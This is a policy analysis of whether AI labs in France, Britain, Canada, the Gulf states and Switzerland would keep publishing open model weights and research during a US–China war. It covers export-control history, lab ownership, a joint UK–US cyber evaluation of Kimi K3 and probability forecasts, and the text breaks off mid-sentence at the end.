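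Chinese customers kept buying during that time and provided more than a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2023. After American pressure, the Dutch government partly revoked one of the remaining licences shortly before it was due to end. In September 2024 it took over licensing of two older ASML machine models that the United States had begun to control directly. Dutch officials thus tightened the restrictions but regained the power to decide on ASML's exports.

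ASML's machines are very large and need spare parts and engineers for years after delivery, so a government can keep limiting what they do after they are sold. The Dutch rules also covered software and technology for the machines, but ASML's engineers continued to present research at public conferences. The case is a good guide to how a European government might respond to a request to restrict AI chips, but a weaker one to what it would do about papers or model weights.

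### RISC-V and the Linux maintainers

Open projects can change who takes part without changing what they publish. RISC-V, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2010, is an open instruction set, a published specification of the basic commands a processor carries out. Companies can design chips around it without paying a licence fee. In November 2019 the foundation that manages RISC-V said it would move from Delaware to Switzerland because foreign members feared that American trade policy could disrupt their access. It completed the move in March 2020.

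The RISC-V foundation moved its headquarters out of the United States as a precaution, since the US had not restricted the technology. Its American members were still subject to US export law, but Washington could no longer give orders to an American headquarters. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties called for limits on American participation, and in 2024 the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks. With or without such limits, Chinese companies already had the published specification.

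An AI lab could also move its headquarters before a war. That might help a small research group that publishes methods. A company with a large data centre in France would gain less, because France would still have authority over the computers and staff there.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, also changed who could take part in the project when he removed Russian maintainers in October 2024. Maintainers decide which changes enter their part of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the removal. Another senior developer later explained that people who worked for companies under American sanctions could not be maintainers.

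The removal happened about 32 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russians lost formal roles and some influence over the code, but even the Russian military could still download it. In a US–China war, a European lab might similarly drop Chinese partners from a project but keep publishing the results.

### What labs in countries at war have published

Several labs in Russia and Israel continued to release models openly while their countries were at war, so war itself did not end open release there. Yandex, a Russian technology company, published YaLM 100B in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It was then one of the largest language models anyone could download. Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, published increasingly large models as the war went on.

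The Israeli company Deci released a language model about two months after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Later, AI21 Labs released its Jamba models and Lightricks released a video-generation model. The Israeli defence ministry's research directorate supported a public leaderboard for Hebrew language models.

| Lab | Country | Open-weight model | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex | Russia | YaLM 100B | June 2022 | 100 billion |
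| Sber | Russia | ruGPT-3.5 | July 2023 | 13 billion |
| Deci | Israel | DeciLM-7B | December 2023 | 7 billion |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba | March 2024 | 52 billion |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.5 Large | August 2024 | 398 billion |
| Lightricks | Israel | LTX-Video | November 2024 | 2 billion |
| Yandex | Russia | YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion |
| Sber | Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion |

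The Russian releases also show that sanctions do not always stop publication. The United States put Sber under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, and GitHub suspended accounts linked to it the same month. Sber still posted later models on Hugging Face, an American company.

These releases are good evidence that a government at war does not automatically stop its labs from publishing, but they are weaker evidence about a war with China. Ukraine could already use better American models, so the Russian releases gave it little. Hamas and Hezbollah, unlike China, had no large AI laboratories that could build on Israeli methods. None of the models in the table was the best in the world, and Yandex kept its stronger YandexGPT 5 Pro private.

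Fission research moved toward secrecy in 1939 because scientists could see that it might lead to a weapon. A general-purpose AI model has many ordinary uses, which makes secrecy harder to justify to a company or its customers. A model that could reliably break into an enemy's military networks would be closer to fission research.

### How closely each case resembles AI weights

The cases involve four kinds of restriction. The times in the table run from a clear request, threat or change in the law to the main act of compliance.

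| What was restricted | Cases | Response | Resemblance to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | CoCom, ASML | Most countries complied, usually within 6 to 12 months | Low for the weights, high for the chips used to train them |
| Services | Google's services for Huawei, Anthropic's hosted models | American companies complied within days | Low once a user has a copy |
| Participation | Linux, RISC-V | Linux removed some developers after 32 months; RISC-V moved before any ban | Moderate, because projects can exclude people and still publish |
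| Publication | Encryption, the Israeli patent, H5N1 | Some researchers waited or asked permission, but publication resumed | High, though weights cost far more to produce |

After the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, Google withdrew its services from new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using the open-source part of Android, but inno3 notes that losing Google's support hurt the company. A lab that stopped hosting its model for Chinese users could cause them similar trouble, even if they could still use the files it had published.

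Users who lose access to an AI service can replace it with an open-weight model, though often a weaker one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in which Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A third-country lab that kept publishing would therefore matter most to users who had lost access to a better service and had no stronger open model available.

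The export controls on encryption are the best guide to what happens after a lab posts its weights. Before that point, ASML is the closer comparison, because a few companies with expensive equipment are much easier to pressure than thousands of programmers. In 1951 the United States withheld goods from Switzerland until the Swiss agreed to restrict their own exports. In a war with China, it could withhold chips from a lab until the lab agreed not to publish. None of these earlier embargoes withheld goods to stop publication, and doing so could be considerably more effective than the controls on encryption were.

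## France, Britain and Canada compared

The United States could pressure labs in France, Britain and Canada by threatening to withhold chips, because they train AI models mainly on American hardware. Each lab's response would also depend on how closely its country's security services work with Washington, who owns the lab, how much it earns from American customers, and what its government has said about open models. By these measures, French labs are the most likely to keep publishing weights during a war and British labs the least. Canada's defence industry is even more closely tied to the United States than Britain's, but since 2025 the Canadian government has had more reason to loosen those ties.

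### How each country handled Huawei

The three governments have already faced one similar American request. From 2019 the United States pressed its allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its network. In May the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and in July Britain announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year.

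Canada waited until May 2022 to announce a ban. Canadian police had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in December 2018, and China responded by detaining two Canadians for almost three years.

France never announced a ban on Huawei equipment. Its cybersecurity agency gave operators permits to use it for three to eight years, and Reuters reported in 2020 that officials had privately told operators not to expect renewals.

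All three countries ended up fairly close to the American position. Britain changed its policy within six months, after new American export rules made the old one hard to keep. France moved slowly and avoided a public decision that China could protest against. If France held back an AI model at Washington's request, it would probably do so just as quietly.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

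France is outside the Five Eyes intelligence group, and it designs and controls its own nuclear force. Its agencies share intelligence with American ones, especially on terrorism, and its domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, used software from the American company Palantir for about a decade. Days after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, the prime minister said the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that France must depend only on itself in areas such as defence, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*.

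Mistral's formal ties with the French armed forces began in March 2025, when it signed a protocol with AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency, according to the ministry. Army Recognition reports that a three-year framework agreement followed in December. It lets the forces use Mistral's models, software and services, and also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists several of the other bodies covered.

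Defence contracts like this can produce closed military models alongside open civilian ones. The army can copy a Mistral model onto its own network and train it further on secret material, such as intelligence reports or sonar recordings. Models memorise some of their training data, so anyone who obtained the new weights might be able to extract secrets from them, and the army has to keep its version private. The original model was never trained on the secret material, so Mistral can still publish it.

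The French state also uses closed models for civil work. The economy ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) set up a trial of Mistral's proprietary models in government software, to run until June 2026. Officials are therefore used to buying closed models from a company that also publishes open ones.

In peacetime, having separate closed models for the military helps protect Mistral's open releases, because the French army can get what it needs without asking the company to keep everything secret. In a long war, the army might need so many of Mistral's engineers and chips that few would be left for public releases. It might also ask to use each new model for several months before Mistral publishes it.

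For now, Mistral's defence work is mostly a French matter. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project seemed too French. That funding might have given other governments a say in how Mistral handled the technology.

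Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company works with the French armed forces and France's allies, and that dual-use export rules apply to this work (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said Mistral claims no say over how the army uses its products because it lacks the democratic legitimacy to decide. A company with that view would very probably obey a French order to withhold a model. It would have less reason to accept an American request that the French government opposed.

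Mensch also said that venture capital funds owned less than 30 percent of Mistral, and that he would have liked European ones but none were available. He said 75 percent of revenue came from Europe, including 30 percent from France. That leaves 25 percent from elsewhere, well below the 40 percent that Nolan reported. French public bodies accounted for only about 10 percent of software revenue, so the French state could not easily make up for a large loss of business abroad.

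### What France means by autonomy

President Emmanuel Macron called the June restrictions "strictly nationalist" and looked for an alternative, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). He also warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A few days later, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he urged people to support open source and prefer European technology (Lellouche, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) also argued for a European digital autonomy that remains open.

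These statements make France the most publicly supportive of open models among the three governments. But strategic autonomy, a French aim since Charles de Gaulle's presidency, means being able to act without another country's permission, and a private French model on French servers would meet that aim as well as a published one. Until the late 1990s, France also generally required people to get official permission to use strong encryption, even at home.

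France's position on Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, suggests how it might bargain. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections to the EU joining after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls. In a war, France would probably refuse to follow American publication rules automatically but might agree to delay the release of a particular model.

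### The Paris labs that publish on principle

Kyutai, a non-profit lab, opened in Paris in November 2023 with about €300 million from the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and a foundation set up by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. It exists to do open research, and in 2024 it published the weights of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. It has few commercial customers whom the US government could pressure to leave, and small speech models would be of little use to China, so governments would probably ignore most of its work.

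AMI Labs, the company of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is more exposed to pressure to stop publishing. LeCun has argued for open research for years, but the company has an office in New York and raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia. It is building models that predict how the physical world will respond to an action. If these worked well in robots, they might also work in drones, and both French and American officials would take an interest.

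Inria, France's national computer science institute, helped create scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library used around the world. Researchers have also trained large open models on French public computers. In 2022 an international group coordinated by Hugging Face used the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Inria's researchers have a strong tradition of publishing. But the government pays them and appoints the institute's head, so it could restrict Inria's work more easily than Kyutai's.

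### What French labs would probably do

In a crisis, Mistral would probably publish its next model on time or a few weeks late, and papers would appear as usual. State authorities tested Large 4 before its release, so French officials could check the next one for serious dangers without a new policy. A longer delay would weaken Mistral's promise that customers need not depend on Washington.

In a regional war, Mistral would probably extend testing of its best model to several months and publish smaller models as usual. France would most likely not be fighting, and European customers would want models that the United States could not switch off. But Mistral would still need American chips and would try to avoid a public dispute. Kyutai and Inria would keep publishing most of their papers, though officials might ask to see work on hacking, drones or much cheaper training.

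If France were fighting in a general war, Mistral would probably give its best weights only to French and allied users. Most AI papers would still appear, though more slowly. French researchers also withheld work in 1939. Joliot refused Szilard's request for secrecy in April, but after France went to war, he and his colleagues deposited a paper on chain reactions at the Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope.

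France might comply with American wishes much sooner. It quietly did so over Huawei, and Mistral's plan to expand its computing capacity a hundredfold depends on American chips. The French state would lose little if Mistral withheld a model, because it could keep a private copy. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also told the inquiry that the company's models could find all the software flaws publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the claim would make it hard for Mistral to argue during a war that its weights offer China nothing new.

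### Google DeepMind's publication limits

Britain's security services are much closer to America's. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, works with the American National Security Agency every day, and British nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. The British defence ministry announced a large partnership with Palantir in September 2025, nine months before France decided to replace the company at the DGSI, its domestic intelligence agency.

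Britain's most important AI lab, London-based DeepMind, has been American-owned since Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's British accounts show that it earns its revenue by selling research services to other companies in Google's group. Google decides which models to release. It keeps the weights of its leading Gemini models private and publishes those of a smaller family, Gemma.

DeepMind has also become more cautious about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its internal reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

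DeepMind published its protein model AlphaFold 3 without giving full access to it. *Nature* printed the paper in May 2024 without the code, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of complaint. DeepMind released the code that November but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. It made these choices in peacetime, for commercial and scientific reasons. In a war, it could extend the same embargoes and access rules, and outsiders might not notice the change.

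The US government could restrict DeepMind through its parent company, Google, without using the foreign direct product rule. Woodward and Rogoyski report that an American executive order in June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. But an order like the one sent to Anthropic that month would be awkward to apply to DeepMind, because its ban on foreign employees would shut many London researchers out of the models they were building. Google would need an exemption immediately, and the British government would have a strong interest in helping it get one.

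### Britain's other labs and its policy on openness

Britain has fewer independent developers of large models than its research strength suggests. Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* names one British company, the AI video software maker Synthesia, alongside France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Stability AI in London has published the weights of image models, but its products would be much less useful to an army than a strong coding model.

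British universities could do more if the government gave them enough computing power. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation for 60 days, the whole machine could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the central estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Many research groups share it, so no single university is likely to get that much. British universities mostly publish papers, code and small specialised models.

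The British government has been less enthusiastic about openness than France's. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain said it wanted more clarity on global governance and national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of open models, but it was an early sign that Britain's emphasis would differ from France's.

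Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) want Britain to use open models as a reserve. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* proposes that European countries keep enough skill, data and computing power to build an adequate replacement quickly if they lose access to the best AI. It compares this to Japan's position of having no nuclear weapons but having the materials and industry to build them fairly fast. It suggests Mistral as the national lead in France, and the AI Security Institute or the government's Incubator for AI in Britain. The plan would encourage open models in peacetime, but in a crisis the participating governments could use the models they had built without publishing them.

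### The joint test of Kimi K3

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, already works closely with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two agencies published their preliminary findings on 23 July.

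In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder quotes the institute's conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

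The comparison has limits. The agencies turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results do not show how those models perform for ordinary customers. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

The Kimi K3 test shows that Britain and the United States can assess a foreign model together within a week. In a war, they could test a French or Canadian model the same way and use the results to ask for a delay, but the test alone would not let them enforce one. TechInformed reports that Moonshot went ahead and published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied had power to act on their findings, and that outside the EU none of the 20 jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

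The British institute, AISI, also works independently. It published its own analysis of the gap between open and closed models in hacking, which showed that the gap had shrunk that year, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Britain could therefore check an American claim that a model was too dangerous to release. France would probably trust a joint British–American finding more if Britain showed that it sometimes disagreed with Washington.

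### What British labs would probably do

In a crisis, Google would probably delay a new open model from DeepMind for a few weeks if American officials asked. University groups would publish their small models and papers as usual. In a regional war, Google would probably stop publishing any open model that could help with hacking or weapons, and DeepMind would hold back more papers on training methods. Most university papers would still appear, although researchers with defence grants might need approval.

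If Britain were fighting in a general war, the British and American governments would want strong models kept private, and DeepMind would have little reason to resist them. British universities would probably accept reviews of papers on a short list of military subjects. Secrecy would be much less likely to spread to ordinary work on medicine, language or the theory of machine learning.

Britain could stay more open than these forecasts suggest because it has few leading open models to restrict. A ban on university releases would anger scientists, deny China very little and rarely meet the necessity test in British law. Companies and public bodies might also want open models as a backup after the June shutdown. About 200 DeepMind researchers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, and in a war some of them might leave for universities or start new labs that publish.

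### Canada's place in American defence

Canada has close military ties to the United States but unusually bad political relations with it. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and they jointly run NORAD, which watches for air and missile attacks on North America. If China fired missiles at Alaska, Canadian officers would help track them from the start.

Canadian companies have competed for American defence contracts on nearly equal terms since the 1950s, and American law counts Canada as part of the US defence industrial base. These ties have lasted through political disagreements. Canada did not fight in Vietnam, but its companies sold the United States about $2.5 billion of war materials. Canada also refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a war over Taiwan, the Canadian government could again stay out of the fighting while Canadian companies continued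 to supply American forces.

Cohere, Canada's main developer of large language models, has both Canadian and American investors, including a Canadian public pension fund, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for computing power at a new data centre in Ontario that the American company CoreWeave would operate. Cohere has worked with Palantir to supply models to customers. American officials could pressure Cohere through its chips, data centre or partners.

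Canada's best-known AI research institutes are non-profits that mostly publish papers and code. Mila, founded in Montreal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 1,000 researchers. The Vector Institute in Toronto opened in 2017 with money from governments and companies, including Google and Nvidia. Many researchers at these institutes have worked for American companies or with colleagues at American universities, so an American request to limit publication might reach them informally long before the Canadian government took a position.

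Mila may also be more willing than the Paris labs to accept limits on publishing model weights. LeCun has generally defended open release, while Bengio has argued that developers should not publish models that could become dangerous weapons. The Canadian government has not taken a side as clearly as Macron has. It has funded domestic computing power and an AI safety institute, but its proposed AI law died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

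### Relations with Washington since 2025

President Trump imposed tariffs on Canada in 2025 and repeatedly said it should become the 51st American state. Mark Carney won that year's election after promising to stand up to him, and Canada has since looked for other partners. In late 2025 it agreed to join an EU programme for buying weapons, and in January 2026 it reached a limited trade deal with China. Reiners says the EU and Canada want to work together to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI.

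Canada has given way when the United States threatened its trade. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. This is probably the best recent guide to how Canada would respond if the United States linked a model release to tariffs. Canada would lose much less by delaying a model than by dropping the tax, which the government expected to raise billions of dollars.

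### What Canadian labs would probably do

In a crisis, Cohere would probably delay publication briefly if officials asked, and Mila and Vector would publish papers normally. In a regional war, Cohere would be more likely than Mistral to keep its best weights private. It already sells private copies to businesses and has relied less on unrestricted publication, so it would give up less. Most academic papers would still appear.

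If Canada fought in a general war, Cohere would very probably supply its best models only to approved users, because the government would not want China to have a model that Canadian and American forces were using. Universities would continue most of their work, but joint projects with American military laboratories would become secret.

Canada could also break with Washington. A prime minister elected to resist American pressure might refuse to let the United States decide what a Canadian lab may publish, particularly if Trump made the request publicly. Canada and the EU could agree on a joint testing period after which their labs would publish. This would be easier to defend than a decision by Canada alone, because the United States would have to threaten both partners to stop it. But Cohere would still depend on American chips, and Canada sells far more to the United States than to the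 EU.

### The forecasts in one table

The table below covers each country's most capable open models and most useful AI papers. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely such work is to be public within six months of being ready, if the lab would have published it in peacetime. The last column assumes that the country itself is fighting.

| Country and output | Crisis | Regional war | General war |
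|---|---|---|---|
| France, weights | Published on time or weeks late (90%) | Published after months of testing (65%) | Kept for French and allied users (15%) |
| France, papers | Normal (95%) | Mostly normal (90%) | Review of military subjects (60%) |
| Britain, weights | Short delay by Google; universities normal (80%) | Strong models private, small ones public (35%) | Private (10%) |
| Britain, papers | Normal, with DeepMind's existing embargoes (95%) | More withheld by DeepMind (75%) | Wider review (45%) |
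| Canada, weights | Short delay (85%) | Private copies for approved customers (45%) | Private (10%) |
| Canada, papers | Normal (95%) | Mostly normal (85%) | Review of military subjects (50%) |

Some events would change these estimates before or during a war. The French figure for weights should fall sharply if the armed forces gained a contractual right to approve Mistral's releases, and rise if Mistral published a flagship model on schedule after a public American objection. The French figure for papers should fall if Inria began to require clearance for all AI research.

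For Britain, the figure for weights should rise if a British-owned lab, with government support, began publishing models as strong as Mistral's. The figure for papers should fall if the main research funders made grants conditional on a security review. For Canada, a binding agreement with the EU on open releases would raise the figure for weights. An American rule that made secrecy a condition of university research funding would lower the figure for papers, because many Canadian academics work on American-funded projects.

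Stopping publication in all three countries would be harder than stopping it in any one of them. If their decisions in a regional war were independent, the chance that all three would withhold their best open weights for six months would be 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 13 percent. American pressure on all three would make that outcome more likely, but the United States would still need the cooperation of France, which has the strongest open lab and the most reason to refuse.

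## The Gulf states, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea

If France, Britain and Canada all held back their best models, people looking for new open weights from a third country would probably turn to Abu Dhabi, Zurich, Tokyo or Seoul. The United Arab Emirates depends on American chips but has no defence treaty with the United States. Switzerland is permanently neutral and owns a supercomputer large enough to train a good model. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States and within easy range of Chinese missiles. In a war over Taiwan, Switzerland would probably keep publishing the longest and Japan would probably stop first.

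### Falcon, K2 and Humain

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released the open-weight models Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B in 2023. It trained the larger one on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Its recent models are much smaller. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters.

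Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, is now more ambitious. In September 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The release includes weights, training data, code and snapshots from different stages of training, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters he wanted to show policymakers that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive". Some of the material was not ready at the announcement, and Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* lists the final version of the 32-billion-parameter model as still to come.

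China might gain more from K2 Horizon's methods than from its weights. In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) describes diffusion distillation, a technique that generates blocks of text in parallel and makes the models run about three times as fast with no loss of quality. If it worked equally well on Chinese models, a Chinese lab short of chips could answer about three times as many requests on the same hardware.

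MBZUAI used to depend on Chinese weights. It built the reasoning model described in *K2-Think* (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In December 2025 it published its own 70-billion-parameter base model, *K2-V2* (2025), with the full training history. A month later MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Think V2, built on that base, with the Emirati company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras as partners. If Beijing stopped Chinese releases during a war, MBZUAI could keep releasing models without them.

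Humain, a Saudi state-backed company founded in May 2025, publishes much less. Saudi Arabia has released a small version of its Arabic model, ALLaM, but Humain offers the larger version through its own chat service. The company is mainly building data centres. In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to the American broadcaster KFGO.

### What the Gulf gave up for chips

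Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's largest AI company. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Microsoft then announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

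G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers because it wanted American chips and partners, although no American law required it to. It might accept limits on publishing for the same reason. Sheikh Tahnoun could weigh the chip deals and the security relationship together, without consulting a parliament or waiting for a court ruling.

The Emirati and Saudi governments have kept closer ties with China than G42 has. Huawei supplies equipment for Emirati mobile networks and opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. China is the biggest buyer of Saudi oil. In a war over Taiwan, both governments would try hard to avoid choosing a side, and they would rather quietly delay a model than publicly ban it.

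Washington has loosened its chip export terms in stages. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies and planned to monitor compliance.

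In July 2026 BIS gave the Emirates much more favourable terms, but did not do the same for Saudi Arabia. The table summarises the new terms from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the Emirates | AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
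| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| Anyone else | No | May apply for approval, with a decision due within 30 days |

The rule does not name TII or MBZUAI. TII might count as a government agency, but MBZUAI, a state-funded university, could be one of the excluded grantees. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that every end user must also be on the list, so buying through an approved company would not solve the problem. Abu Dhabi's leading open lab may therefore have weaker rights to new chips than the Emirati army.

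In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS said it was easing the controls partly to reward wartime help, citing Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also describes the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. In a war with China, Washington could ask the UAE to help by limiting what its AI labs publish.

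### Whether a chip licence could forbid publishing

BIS routinely attaches conditions to export licences, and a buyer who breaks one can lose future supplies. It could bar the buyer from publishing the weights of any model above a certain size that the buyer trains on the chips. The published exclusion would not prevent this, because BIS would be controlling the hardware and the buyer would have agreed to the terms.

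No known licence bans the buyer from publishing, and the July 2026 rule contains nothing about publishing. The requirements attached to the November 2025 approvals are harder to judge because the Commerce Department announced them only in general terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publicising them as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon ten months after the approvals, so it was presumably not banned from publishing, but it was not one of the two buyers.

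Under the July rule, the Emirati government and G42 no longer need the licences to which BIS could have attached a condition. But BIS can amend its list of approved recipients overnight, since it issued the rule without public comment and with immediate effect. The 2027 expiry date also gives Washington a chance to ask G42 for new promises. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep their approval. If they have, the Commerce Department could send them the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

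Other partners have recently fared worse than the Emirates. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced that advanced AI chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need new licences, because of a higher risk that buyers there would divert them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Thailand, unlike the Emirates, is an American treaty ally. A Singaporean lab hoping to attract researchers who want to escape secrecy elsewhere would now first need licences for its advanced chips.

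### Gulf releases before and after the Iran war began

Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This provides a small test of whether Gulf labs publish while their countries are under attack. The table lists the main releases before and after the war began.

| Date | Lab | Release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | MBZUAI | K2-Think |
| December 2025 | MBZUAI | K2-V2 |
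| December 2025 | Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI | Jais 2 |
| 5 January 2026 | TII | Falcon-H1-Arabic |
| 5 January 2026 | TII | Falcon H1R 7B |
| 28 January 2026 | MBZUAI | K2 Think V2 |
| **28 February 2026** | | **War begins** |
| 28 March 2026 (paper) | TII | Falcon Perception |
| 3 September 2026 | MBZUAI | K2 Horizon |
| 6 October 2026 | TII | Falcon-Emirati |
| 7 October 2026 | TII | Falcon ASR |

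Several of these are language projects with little military value. Zawya published the announcement of Jais 2, an Arabic model, and TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents three more. In October, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the Emirati dialect, and *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) followed with one for speech recognition.

The most interesting case is Falcon Perception, a model that finds and outlines objects in a picture from a typed description, such as "the red car", even among hundreds of others. It would also be useful for searching drone footage. TII posted the paper four weeks into the war and had the weights online by early April, according to TII's *Falcon Perception* page on Hugging Face. TII (2026) publicised the model on 3 May. However, *Falcon Perception* (2026) compares the model with SAM 3, which Meta had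 already published, so withholding Falcon Perception would have denied Iran very little.

The dates could also mean that the war slowed publication. Six of the listed releases came in the six months before it began and only one in the six months after. If each of the seven had been equally likely to come before or after the war began, the chance of at least six coming before would be 8 in 128, or about 6 percent. But K2 Horizon came out just six days after the second period ended, and including it raises the chance to 37 in 256, or about 14 percent.

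Even these percentages overstate the evidence. TII released two models on the same day, so the releases are not independent, and the list omits minor releases. A gap of several months is also normal for a lab training a much larger model, as MBZUAI presumably was. A Gulf lab did publish a capable vision model during a nearby war, but this is very weak evidence of how the same lab would respond to an American request to stop publishing. Iran had no large AI labs, and Washington is not known to have made such a request to anyone in the Gulf.

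### Apertus and Swiss neutrality

In September 2025 the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training code, snapshots from the training run and tools for rebuilding the dataset, all under permissive terms, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the whole process.

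Swiss taxpayers paid for most of Apertus. The board that oversees the federal technology institutes gave the wider research programme about 20 million francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner and hosts the model for businesses. Apertus does not need to make a profit, so losing American customers would not worry its developers much.

The hardware is almost entirely American in design. Apertus came from Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which the Texas company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built. The developers trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives:

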